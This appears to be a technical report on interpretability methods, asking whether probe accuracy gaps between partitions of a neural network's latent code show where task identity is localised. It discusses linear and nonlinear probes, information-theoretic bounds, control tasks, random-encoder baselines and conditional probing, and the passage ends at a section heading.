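# Probing whether one partition of a learned latent code carries task identity

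## The question, the parts of a latent code, and how a probe is run

A *latent code* is the vector, or set of vectors, that a trained neural network computes from an input and uses in its later computation. No one assigns meanings to the individual numbers in these vectors beforehand. Training determines what information they hold, and people usually can't identify it just by looking at the numbers.

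Some designers try to reserve one part of the code for the task (mirror this shape, copy the first letter, put the bowl in the drawer) and leave the rest for everything else, such as what a scene looks like and where the objects are. They do this mostly for practical reasons. If the task is encoded separately, an engineer can change it while keeping the scene the same, or block one task without harming the others. But training may not produce this separation.

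To test whether one part of a latent code carries task identity, researchers train a small classifier on each part separately to predict the task. When accuracy is high for one part and low for another, they tend to conclude that the task information is in the first part. That may be right, but the two accuracies alone don't establish it. The question is how much of that conclusion they support and what other evidence is needed for the rest.

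In this report, a *partition* is one designated part of a latent code, not the division of the code into parts. The *target partition* is the part that should carry the task, and the *other partition* should not carry it. *Task identity* is the label that says which of a fixed set of tasks or rules an example belongs to. The label "task 7" distinguishes that task from the rest but doesn't describe how to perform it, so a code could carry the label perfectly without encoding anything about the procedure. *Localisation* is the claim that task identity is in the target partition and not in the other, and *leakage* is task information in the other partition.

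### Four ways of dividing a code

The simplest partition is a block of coordinates. An autoencoder, which compresses an input and then rebuilds it, can have one block for content and another for style. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the code of a robot's world model in this way. Training ties one block to the robot's physical state, such as its joint positions, and leaves a complementary block free to represent the appearance of objects and background. A penalty on the weights selects which coordinates join the first block, so training also determines the boundary between the blocks.

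A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, holds its code as many vectors called tokens, so a partition can be a group of tokens. In *RoSeViT*, Liu and Shang (2026) give a puzzle-solving vision model a few controller tokens for the puzzle's rule and 1,024 workspace tokens for the grid that the rule transforms.

Networks that compute in repeated steps carry a state from one step to the next, and some carry two states. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, has a high-level state that changes slowly and a low-level state that changes several times as often. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) analyzed this model on Sudoku and maze puzzles in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*.

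A subspace is a partition that a researcher finds after training. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) average the internal state for each task after a long context, subtract the average over all tasks, and treat the span of these differences as the task subspace.

How a partition is chosen affects how informative a test of it is. A block or token group that the designer fixed in advance can fail the test, because training may have encoded task identity elsewhere. A subspace built from task averages is very unlikely to fail on the examples used to build it, because the researcher used their labels to choose the directions in which the tasks differ. The evaluation therefore has to exclude those examples.

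### Running the probe

A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict a label from a network's latent code while the network's weights are frozen, or held fixed. If the weights could change, training the probe could also alter the code to make the label easier to predict, and the result would describe a different network from the one under study.

Feng, Sun and Li (2026) describe a recent version of the procedure in *PAIR*, in enough detail to follow. Their system turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They took 500 frames, divided equally among the ten simulated manipulation tasks in LIBERO-Spatial, ran them through the frozen network, and stored each resulting code with its task label.

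Each code consisted of eight tokens, but a probe needs a single vector. The two common ways to get one are pooling and flattening. Pooling averages the tokens, which gives a vector as short as one token but loses track of which token contributed what. Flattening joins the tokens end to end, which keeps every number in its place but makes the input long. Liu and Shang's workspace has 1,024 tokens of 512 coordinates each, so flattening it would give a vector of 524,288 numbers, from which a probe with a few hundred training examples could memorize almost any labelling. If a researcher flattens a small partition and pools a large one, the two accuracies differ for a reason unrelated to where the network represents the task.

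Feng and colleagues flattened each latent code into a vector and put all coordinates on a common scale. If the vector had more than 128 coordinates, they kept only the 50 directions along which the codes varied most. This makes the probe easier to train, but it can discard task information that lies along a direction of little variation.

The next step is to split the examples into a training set and a test set for the probe. Frames from one robot trajectory closely resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies of the test frames into the training set. Feng and colleagues instead divided whole trajectories into five groups, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, rotating which group was used for testing. They computed the scaling and the 50 directions from the training groups alone.

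The standard probe is linear. For an input vector z with d coordinates and a set of K tasks it computes

p = softmax(Wz + b)

where W is a table of K × d weights and b a list of K constants. Row k of W, multiplied with z and added to the k-th constant, gives a score for task k. The softmax function exponentiates the K scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into K probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y) over the training examples, where p(y) is the probability that the probe gave to the correct task. A probe that learned nothing and gave each of ten tasks a probability of one tenth would have a loss of log 10, about 2.30; a probe that was always right and always certain would have a loss of zero. The probe's answer is the task with the highest probability. A *small-network probe* puts one or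 two hidden layers between z and the softmax and can therefore pick up patterns that no weighted sum of the coordinates would reveal.

The researcher repeats the procedure on the other partition with the same examples, split and type of probe, but trains new weights because each partition has its own coordinates. This gives an accuracy on held-out examples for each partition, which the researcher compares with the *chance level*, the accuracy of guessing without looking at the code. For K equally frequent tasks, the chance level is 1/K. The *accuracy gap* is the accuracy on the target partition minus the accuracy on the other.

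In the robot study, probe accuracy was 87.8% for the tokens that the network computes from images and the instruction, and 35.2% for a second set computed from recorded expert movements, with chance at 10%. This wide gap is weak evidence about localisation because the two sets of tokens come from separate encoders with different inputs and are not partitions of one code. One encoder receives the instruction, which nearly names the task, while the other receives only a short stretch of movement. The same protocol can be used on a divided code, but this gap can't be used to infer where such a code carries task identity.

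### Two copying tasks

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, probed for task identity in two-layer transformers trained on strings of five symbols. In the copy-first task the right answer is the first symbol of the string, and in the copy-last task it is the last, so the answer to *fhdsi* is either *f* or *i*. The network receives four strings with their answers and then a fifth without one. The input has no task label, and both tasks draw their symbols at random from the same vocabulary, so the network can identify the task only by comparing the four strings with their answers.

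The experimenters trained networks on two schedules. Some networks saw the two tasks in equal proportion throughout, while others began with 90% copy-last and moved gradually to an even mix. All 100 networks on the uneven schedule learned to handle new sequences, compared with 22 of 100 on the even one. In the other 78, training loss kept falling but performance on new sequences didn't improve, which looks like memorising. For comparisons between the schedules, the experimenters kept only networks with at least 90% accuracy on both tasks.

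The probe was linear and used 500 fresh examples of each task, with cross-validation and a chance level of 50%. It read the vector at the query position, where the network processes the unanswered string, at five depths: before the first layer, and after the attention block and the feed-forward block of each layer. (Attention lets one position draw information from others; the feed-forward block works on each position separately.) The first reading checks the method. Before any attention, the vector depends only on the symbol at that position and on the position, so it cannot contain the task, and a probe that found the task there would be detecting a flaw in the data.

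Task identity was strongly readable only in the later layers of the networks trained on the uneven schedule. The evenly trained networks must still have had some representation of the task, since they solved both tasks, and solving both requires telling them apart.

Bruijns and colleagues used *interventions*, which change part of a network's computation to see whether the output changes, to find which part of the network to examine. They replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average. In the evenly trained networks, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last, so both tasks depended on that block. In the unevenly trained networks, accuracy fell to about 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last.

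A further experiment misled the network by switching the answers in the four examples to the opposite rule, then restored single components from the original run. In the evenly trained networks, restoring the input to the attention block's keys, the vectors that help determine which positions attention draws from, was enough to undo the effect. A network computes keys at every position, and the probe had read only one position. The task in these networks therefore probably influences which positions attention draws from without ever appearing as a readable label at the query position. This is an inference from the two results together; the paper itself describes the difference as one between shared and separate circuits.

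The difference affected what happened when the experimenters trained the networks further to refuse one of the tasks. The evenly trained networks began to refuse the other task too, but the unevenly trained ones mostly did not.

### Present, easy to read, used

"This partition encodes the task" can mean at least three things, and the copying networks show why it matters which.

A partition can carry task identity in the sense that the identity is *present*, meaning that some procedure, however contrived, could name the task from the partition more often than chance. A probe establishes presence if it reliably beats chance on held-out examples. Failing to beat chance does not rule presence out, because the procedure that works may be nonlinear or need more examples than the researcher had. Presence is also a weak claim, since a network that mixes its tokens at every layer is likely to contain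 traces of the task in many places where nobody intended them.

Saying that a partition carries task identity can mean that task identity is *easy to read*, so that a simple probe of a stated type recovers it. The standard illustration, reviewed by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, is a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the label was instead "mine or yours", from the standpoint of the player to move, they reached 99%. The two labels are closely related, since anyone who knows whose stone it is and which colour is to move also knows the stone's colour. But a weighted sum can't combine those two facts. The information was available in both cases, and the first result was poor because of the choice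 of label. Lee and colleagues conclude more generally that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location in the model, feature and dataset. A claim about a partition must specify the same things.

It can also mean that the network *uses* the task identity in that partition, so that changing the task information there would change the output. Probe accuracy cannot show this, because the researcher adds the probe and the network's later layers may read something else. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) trained linear classifiers on tokens whose internal states do not transfer the task when transplanted into another run of the model. Even for a group of tasks with less reliable results, the classifiers generalised with 75–80% accuracy, compared with 3–6% for guessing. The failed transplants don't prove that the model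 ignores those states, but they do show that a classifier's ability to name the task from a token's state doesn't mean that state is enough to make the model perform it.

Information that is used or easily read must be present, but it can be used without being easy to read, and vice versa. The evenly trained copying networks used the task, although a linear probe at the query position could not read it clearly. A partition may also contain an easily read label that nothing downstream depends on.

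Suppose a network with a divided code performs ten equally frequent tasks, so chance accuracy is 10%. A linear probe identifies the task with 92% accuracy from the target partition and 31% from the other, a gap of 61 points. Even with only 500 held-out examples, the standard error on the 31% would be about two points, so sampling error does not explain why it is above chance. Task identity is therefore present in both partitions, and strict localisation fails. A linear probe can still read the task far more easily from the target partition. These results don't show which partition the network uses, because nonlinear later layers might recover much more from the other partition than the probe did, and the network could produce all its outputs from that partition.

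## What the accuracy of a probe measures

A claim that task identity is recoverable from a partition is incomplete unless it specifies the class of probes that can recover it, such as linear classifiers or networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. Even then, the accuracy doesn't measure how much of the computation needed to identify the task is done by the probe. Information theory provides a quantity that doesn't depend on a probe, but it is a poor guide to what a network has done with its input.

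### Information in the input and in the code

Let T be the task of a randomly drawn example and Z its latent code. The entropy H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about the task before anyone looks at the code. For ten equally frequent tasks it is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy H(T|Z) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has the code and knows exactly how probable each task is given each value of it. The *mutual information* is the difference:

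I(T;Z) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

The mutual information between the code and the task is zero when the two are independent, and 3.32 bits when the code determines which of the ten tasks it is.

A frozen network computes Z from the input X alone, so Z can't contain any information about the task that X doesn't. This is the *data-processing inequality*, I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;X), and it also applies at each later layer. Yet probe accuracy often rises with depth, and the copying experiments of Bruijns and colleagues show how this can happen. The four solved strings in the input nearly always settle which task it is, so the raw input contains almost the full bit that separates two tasks. But a linear probe adds up a separate contribution from each symbol, and no such sum can represent whether two symbols match. Once a layer has compared the symbols and stored the result along one direction, a linear probe can read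 it, even though the layer has added no information about the task.

The inequality holds for complete layers, but a single token or block can gain task information from one layer to the next because the network moves information between parts of its code. This happened at the query position in the unevenly trained copying networks.

Many networks also lose very little information about their input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Two different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, so the vectors determine the sentence and have the same mutual information with any grammatical property as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to a partition. If no two inputs give exactly the same values in the other partition,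 then that partition holds as much task information as the input does, whatever its designer intended. Mutual information alone therefore can't distinguish a code that represents the task explicitly from one that merely preserves the input.

### What 92% and 31% guarantee

Fano's inequality turns each accuracy in the ten-task example, 92% on the target partition and 31% on the other, into a minimum amount of information. If a classifier names one of K tasks from Z with error rate e, then

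H(T|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

To see why, suppose someone has the classifier's answer and wants to know the true task. They first need to learn whether the answer is right, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. The answer is wrong a fraction e of the time, and then they also need to learn which of the other K − 1 tasks is correct, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

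For the target partition e is 0.08, so the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.402 + 0.254 = 0.656 bits. Taking this from 3.322 leaves at least 2.67 bits of task information. For the other partition e is 0.69, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.893 + 2.187 = 3.080 bits, and the minimum is 0.24 bits. (The calculation treats the measured accuracies as exact; sampling error would move both minimums a little.)

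Both figures are lower bounds, so subtracting 0.24 from 2.67 does not give the difference in information between the partitions. A partition on which a linear probe reaches 31% may hold all 3.32 bits in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Even the best possible classifier's accuracy can understate the information in a code. If a code narrows the ten tasks to three equally likely ones, it carries log₂(10/3), or 1.74 bits, but no classifier can exceed 33% accuracy, and Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.29 bits at that accuracy.

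The probe's cross-entropy loss gives a better minimum. Pimentel and colleagues use the fact that, with the loss L in bits,

I(T;Z) ≥ H(T) − L

A probe that assigned a probability of one third to each task on the shortlist would have a loss of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and the bound would be the correct 1.74 bits. Accuracy depends only on which task the probe ranks first, while the loss also depends on the probabilities it assigns. The drawback is that overconfident errors greatly increase the loss. If the probe gives the correct task a probability of 0.001, the loss on that example is about ten bits. A badly calibrated probe with respectable accuracy can therefore produce a useless or even negative bound.

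### Information that a given probe can use

In 2020 Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that puts the choice of probe into the definition. They called it V-information, after the letter for the family of allowed classifiers, and "usable information" is the plainer name. For a family V, let

H_V(T|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T|Z)]

This is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can approach when it receives the code. Let H_V(T|∅) be the lowest loss without the code, which for K equally frequent tasks is log₂ K. The usable information is

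I_V(Z → T) = H_V(T|∅) − H_V(T|Z)

If the classifier family V contains every possible classifier, the V-information equals the mutual information between the partition and task identity. It is usually smaller for linear classifiers, and enlarging the family can't reduce it. A researcher estimates it by subtracting a trained probe's held-out loss from the entropy of the task labels. Ten equally likely tasks have an entropy of about 3.32 bits, so a loss of 1 bit gives an estimate of 2.32 bits.

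Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. In the copying tasks, a layer that compares symbols increases the amount of information that linear probes can use. This fits what people tend to mean when they say that a network "represents" the task better in deeper layers. However, the amount of usable information is meaningful only relative to the probe family V.

The choice of V can affect a probe's score more than it affects comparisons between scores. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested this in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, using reconstruction instead of labels. They measured how much of a layer's input a decoder could rebuild from the layer's output in nine image-recognition networks. They began with a linear decoder, then added a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the output. In layers that truly compress their input,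 wider decoders kept recovering more, so the researchers treat their scores as lower bounds. But in 18 of 20 cases, whether the trained layer scored above or below an untrained one stayed the same from the linear decoder to the widest. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who compares two codes with the same probe, though the two exceptions show that the order can reverse.

### The dispute over simple and powerful probes

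Researchers have disagreed about how to choose the family of classifiers, which matters if the result depends on it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued for caution about powerful probes. When a code preserves its input, an expressive enough classifier with enough examples can learn any labelling of that input. Its high accuracy may then reflect the classifier more than how the network organised the code.

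They measured this with a *control task*, which replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that a probe can only memorise. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The real task was to name each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

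| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point and lowered selectivity by more than 21 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off coordinates during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not solve the problem, as control accuracy with the large hidden layer was 93.4%. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that score high on the real task and low on the control, and in their tests linear probes did this most reliably. They acknowledged that the simpler probe missed some syntactic information. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically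 depends, a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%.

Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that a researcher who wants to know how much the code contains should use the strongest probe available. Every probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the property, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the code encodes a property or the probe has learned it, because a probe that predicts held-out labels from the code alone must be using information in the code. They also objected to judging probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, so choosing probes for high selectivity favors those that are bad at remembering words, even though remembering words is part of knowing a language.

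They acknowledge that, by their argument, a perfect probe on a code that loses no information measures the input and reveals nothing specific to the network. They therefore compared BERT's vectors with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and estimated how much information BERT added. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For parts of speech, the estimate was positive in only five of eleven languages, including English, where it was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. In the other six it was slightly negative, which is impossible for the true quantity because BERT's vector determines the word and hence the word's fixed vector. Even their best probes fell short of the perfect probe that the argument assumes. They concluded that the field needed a formal account of how easy information is to extract.

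The two sides agree on the mathematics, but Pimentel and colleagues ask what a code contains, while Hewitt and Liang ask how it is arranged. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe's failure reveals little about the contents. Hewitt and Liang are also right that a powerful probe can succeed without revealing much about the arrangement. A study of task identity usually makes claims about both, so it makes sense to report a linear probe and the strongest probe the data can support, and to state which probe supports each claim.

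### Control tasks when the label is a task

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the same words appear in the training and test sets. A control for task identity needs a similar overlap. Suppose a researcher gives each robot trajectory a random task label and, as is proper, holds out whole trajectories for testing. No probe, however powerful, can predict the held-out labels better than chance, so control accuracy is low and selectivity looks misleadingly high. The random label must instead belong to something that recurs in both sets, such as the starting arrangement of objects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a state's position in a chain of reasoning for this purpose.

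There is also some doubt about what control accuracy measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model instead of adding a classifier. It reached 74.48% on the random part-of-speech control, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the code can't contain the control labels because they are random, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. That assumption is doubtful, since a code that identifies the word already contains everything needed to look up its random tag.

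High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but it does not rule out a shortcut. If every kitchen task in a dataset takes place under brighter light, brightness predicts the task on new examples as well, and a probe that relies on brightness will be both accurate and selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did, therefore goes too far for task identity when it takes a high value to mean that the code genuinely encodes the property.

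### Counting the examples a probe needs

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two codes even if it learns the task from one after a few examples and from the other only after many. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that reflects this difference. The *description length* is the number of bits that a sender who knows the task labels needs to transmit them all to a receiver who has only the latent codes.

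In the version that is easiest to follow, the sender transmits a first block of n₁ labels with no help from the codes, at log₂ K bits each. Both parties train the same probe on that block. The probe's predictions then make the next block cheaper, since a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Both retrain on everything sent so far and go on to the next block. The total is

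L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | zᵢ)

where the sum runs over the later examples and each p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it.

With ten tasks and 500 examples, sending every label without the codes takes about 1,661 bits. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a probe performs at chance until it has enough examples and is then perfect. Probes on two partitions would both reach 100% accuracy by the end of training, but the total would be 166 bits for a partition that needs 50 examples and 1,329 bits for one that needs 400.

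Voita and Titov presented the method as a way to avoid searching for a selective probe. They kept the two-hidden-layer probe with the default settings that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective, and argued that description length doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. A powerful probe can still memorise arbitrary labels, but it needs many examples to do so, and the early ones take many bits to encode. Description length still depends on the probe, its training procedure and the number of examples, so two description lengths are comparable only when all three match.

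### A feature that a linear probe misses

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a puzzle in 2026 that shows a linear probe can fail completely. A small network takes a short text, encoded as 384 numbers, and predicts whether the text has each of eight properties, such as containing a question, mentioning food or mentioning a country. Its accuracy is above 95% on each property. The puzzle concerns the network's second hidden layer, a code of 64 coordinates.

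One solver trained a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer for each of eight text properties. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Both probes scored at least 0.995 on seven of the properties. On the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the probe with a hidden layer scored 0.987.

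Let u be the position of a text's code along one direction in the 64-dimensional space. The sign of u indicates whether the text mentions food, and the size of u indicates whether it mentions a country. Texts that mention a country have u near zero, while the others have u far from zero on either side. A linear probe can only set a threshold on u, and any threshold leaves texts without a country on both sides. More generally, when all tasks or classes have the same average code, a linear probe trained on cross-entropy can do no better than ignore the code. A hidden layer can detect a country with two units, max(0, u − c) and max(0, −u − c), whose sum is zero when u is between −c and c and positive outside that band. Along the direction that the linear food probe had found, u² alone gave an AUC of 0.976 for country.

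XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is present, is the textbook example of a label that a linear classifier can't capture. It depends on the product of the positions along two directions, u₁u₂, and neither direction helps alone. The country label depends on only one direction. The solver tested for both structures. The best match from combining any two of the other seven properties by XOR, AND or OR agreed with the country label on 51.2% of texts, which is about chance. The solver then fitted a quadratic score, xᵀAx, to the code's main directions of variation and examined the eigenvalues of A, which give the curvature along each axis. XOR would produce two large eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, whereas a band along one direction would produce one large eigenvalue. The fitted matrix had one eigenvalue of −8.47, more than three times the size of the next, and its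 axis lay close to the food direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.87.

A network made for a puzzle shows only that such a code is possible, not that it is common. But Lee and colleagues list several features that researchers have found in curved arrangements in ordinary networks: days of the week on a circle, numbers on a spiral, and a token's position in a sequence on concentric shells. A linear probe can still read some of these. It can identify each of seven points on a circle, because each is the farthest point in its own direction and so can get the highest score in a softmax over linear scores. It fails on concentric shells because they share a centre, much as it fails on the country label.

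The solver also trained a new network against a linear classifier that predicted the country label from two coordinates set aside for it. The linear AUC fell to 0.519, but a small network still scored 0.974. Training a partition against a linear classifier can therefore rearrange the information without removing it, so a low linear score after such training is poor evidence that the information is absent.

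### Comparing with an untrained network

The code of a network with random weights still depends on the input, so a probe may be able to read the task from it even though the network has learned nothing. The *random-encoder baseline* tests for this by running the same probe on the code of an untrained network with the same architecture.

When Hewitt and Liang did this for ELMo, a linear probe predicted part of speech almost as accurately from an untrained version (96.3%) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6%). Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words.

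In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to distinguish three kinds of decay from 512-coordinate codes. The data came from time projection chambers, detectors that record the tracks of charged particles as clouds of points in three dimensions. Always naming the most common class gave 54.3% accuracy. The probe reached 99.8% with an untrained PointNet-type encoder, which processes each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature. Training the encoder raised that to 99.99%. The architecture and the data therefore account for almost all of the accuracy, which the last figure alone would not show.

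Wheeler and colleagues report that random weights accounted for more than half of the linear probe's improvement in all 16 combinations of architecture and task. They measured improvement in macro-F1, which averages over classes and so gives a low score to a baseline that always predicts the same class. In some cases, accuracy leads to a different conclusion. On one two-class task, the untrained convolutional encoder gave 52.1% accuracy against a baseline of 51.7%, and training raised it to between 62.7% and 64.3%, depending on the training data, so nearly all of the improvement came from training. The general finding still holds, but how much a probe can recover from an untrained network depends heavily on the architecture and the task, so each study has to measure its own untrained baseline.

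For a divided code, the baseline also includes probing both partitions of the untrained network. If a probe on the untrained target partition already reaches 90% accuracy, then 92% after training is little evidence that training put task information there. The partition still contains that information both before and after training, and the trained network may well use it.

### Why large codes are easy to read

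The success of random encoders has a mathematical explanation, which Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, set out in October. Suppose an input has k underlying factors, such as the positions of objects, and a random network computes d features of it. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear readout recovers the factors with a mean squared error of at most ε, provided that

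d ≥ k B² R² / (ε δ)

Here B limits how large any feature can be, and R limits how complicated each factor is as a function of the input. The proof writes each factor as a weighted average over all the random features the network could have drawn. A readout from d of them is a sample from that average, so its guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The argument doesn't involve learning. The result concerns smooth quantities, so it applies to task labels only where a smooth function of the input can separate the tasks. It also guarantees only that a good readout exists, not that a probe will find it from a few hundred examples.

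In a simulation with two factors, a linear readout could recover the factors almost perfectly from an untrained network once its width reached about 100. To distinguish trained from untrained networks, Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the regression and measured the share of the code's total variance that the factors could predict. At a width of 1,024, the share was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained network, although a linear readout recovered the factors from all three.

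The researchers then tested DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, on drawn scenes of people and animals whose positions they knew. A linear probe on 768 coordinates explained 88% of the variance in the positions, compared with 33% for the same architecture with random weights. Much of that difference came from the probe's fixed penalty on large weights. The random features varied far less in total, so the penalty constrained the probe much more on them. When the researchers chose the penalty separately for each code by cross-validation, the figures became 91% and 66%, and the difference shrank from 55 points to 25. Two partitions of one code can differ in scale in the same way.

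A linear probe on the raw images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, did better still, explaining 99.5% of the variance in the positions. DINOv3 had made the positions slightly harder for a linear probe to read than they were in the input, so its 91% is not evidence that the network extracted them. A probe on the raw input takes little compute and should serve as a second baseline alongside the untrained network.

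When the code was predicted from the positions instead, the positions accounted for 18% of the variance in DINOv3's code and 2% in the untrained network's, a much sharper contrast than the probes gave. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting this share alongside accuracy, but it has weaknesses too. On dSprites, a set of images of single shapes on plain backgrounds, the untrained network had the higher share, 61% against 9%. They point out that a few factors account for much of the variation between pixels in such simple pictures, and that the same is true of the code of a random network that stays close to its input. A direction with a small share can also still matter, because later layers can multiply a weak signal by large weights.

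## When an accuracy gap between partitions shows localisation

Suppose a probe names the task more accurately from the target partition than from the other partition. The inference from this gap to localisation has the following steps:

1. The probe is equally able on both partitions.
2. The partitions are comparable in width, scale and noise.
3. Neither accuracy is so close to 100% that it can't register a difference.
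4. The probe can get the label only from a representation of the task.
5. Accuracy is higher on the target partition.
6. Therefore task identity is in the target partition and not in the other.

The conclusion can be false even if all five premises are true. For example, identifying one of four equally frequent tasks takes two bits. If the target partition holds both bits and the other partition holds only the first, a fair probe reaches 100% accuracy on the target partition and 50% on the other, where the first bit only narrows the choice to two tasks. The gap is 50 points, even though the other partition holds half of the task information.

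An accuracy gap shows only that a probe can extract more task information from the target partition than from the other. Localisation also requires the probe's accuracy on the other partition to be at chance. Even chance accuracy isn't quite enough, because that partition may still help to identify the task when combined with the target partition.

### One bit in different places

With two equally frequent tasks, task identity is one bit. If attention copies that bit from the target partition into the other, both probes reach 100% accuracy and the gap is zero. Because of this *redundancy*, someone who looked only at the gap might conclude that the target partition has no special connection with the task, even though it fully encodes the task's identity.

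*Synergy* also produces no gap. Suppose each partition contains a random bit and the task label is the XOR of the two. Either bit alone predicts the label with only 50% accuracy, but both together determine it. Something similar could happen in a robot's code if the target partition represented "move the object on the left" and the other partition represented which object is on the left. Neither partition alone would show whether the task is to move the bowl or the plate.

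An accuracy gap can also appear when both partitions carry the same information about the task. Suppose the target partition holds the task bit in one coordinate, while the other partition holds it in two coordinates that match for one task and differ for the other. A linear probe trained on cross-entropy reaches 100% on the target partition but stays at chance on the other, for the same reason that it missed the country label in BlueDot's puzzle. A probe with two hidden units closes the gap by reaching 100% on both partitions.

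The table gives the usable information in bits for each case. The last two columns show how much one partition adds for a probe that already has the other. The first three rows assume a small-network probe.

| Code | Target alone | Other alone | Gap | Target adds to other | Other adds to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit in the target partition only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit copied into both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
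| Bit is the XOR of the two partitions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit in both, as an XOR within the other; linear probe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same code; small-network probe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and fourth rows have identical numbers, although the first code carries task identity in one partition and the fourth carries it in both. A researcher with only a linear probe couldn't tell the two codes apart.

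### What one partition adds to the other

*Conditional probing* (2021) distinguishes two ways of comparing a code with a baseline, and both carry over to partitions. Write A for the target partition and B for the other, with H_V as before for the lowest loss that probes of family V can approach. *Baselined probing* trains a probe on each partition separately and subtracts the results:

I_V(A → T) − I_V(B → T) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|A)

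This is the accuracy gap expressed in bits instead of percentage points. *Conditional probing* measures how much A improves the predictions of a probe that already has B:

I_V(A → T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|A,B)

The researcher trains one probe on B joined to a vector of zeros and another on B joined to A, then subtracts the second probe's held-out loss from the first's. The zeros keep the two inputs the same length. Both probes receive B, so the difference doesn't count information in A that B already provides.

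The same calculation with the partitions swapped gives what B adds to A. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the loss on both partitions together:

I_V(A → T | B) − I_V(B → T | A) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|A)

The right-hand side is the gap, so the gap is the difference between what A adds to B and what B adds to A, and it doesn't determine the size of either. This is why the copied bit and the XOR both have a gap of zero in the table.

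The conditional values aren't enough alone either. In the four-task example, the target partition adds one bit to what the other carries, and the other adds nothing to the target. A code with one bit in the target partition and none in the other gives the same two values, but the separate losses distinguish the two codes. A study can cover all these cases by training just one extra probe, on both partitions together, and reporting four numbers: the entropy of the labels, the loss on each partition, and the joint loss.

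Conditioning stops shared information from counting towards the target partition's score, but it doesn't correct for a poor choice of probe. In the fourth row of the table, the linear probe attributes a full extra bit to the target partition, even though the other partition already contains that bit. A linear probe also fails to detect the synergy in the third row.

A partition can add information about the label that it doesn't contain on its own. In the XOR code, each partition adds one bit when added to the other, for a total of two bits, although the label's entropy is only one bit. This happens because the information is in the combination of the two partitions. Conditioning also doesn't remove a shortcut that only the target partition records, since it counts as new information. With few examples, joining a wide partition to the input can make the probe worse on held-out data. The estimate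 may then be negative, although the true quantity can't be, since a probe could always give the added coordinates zero weight.

### Width, scale and noise

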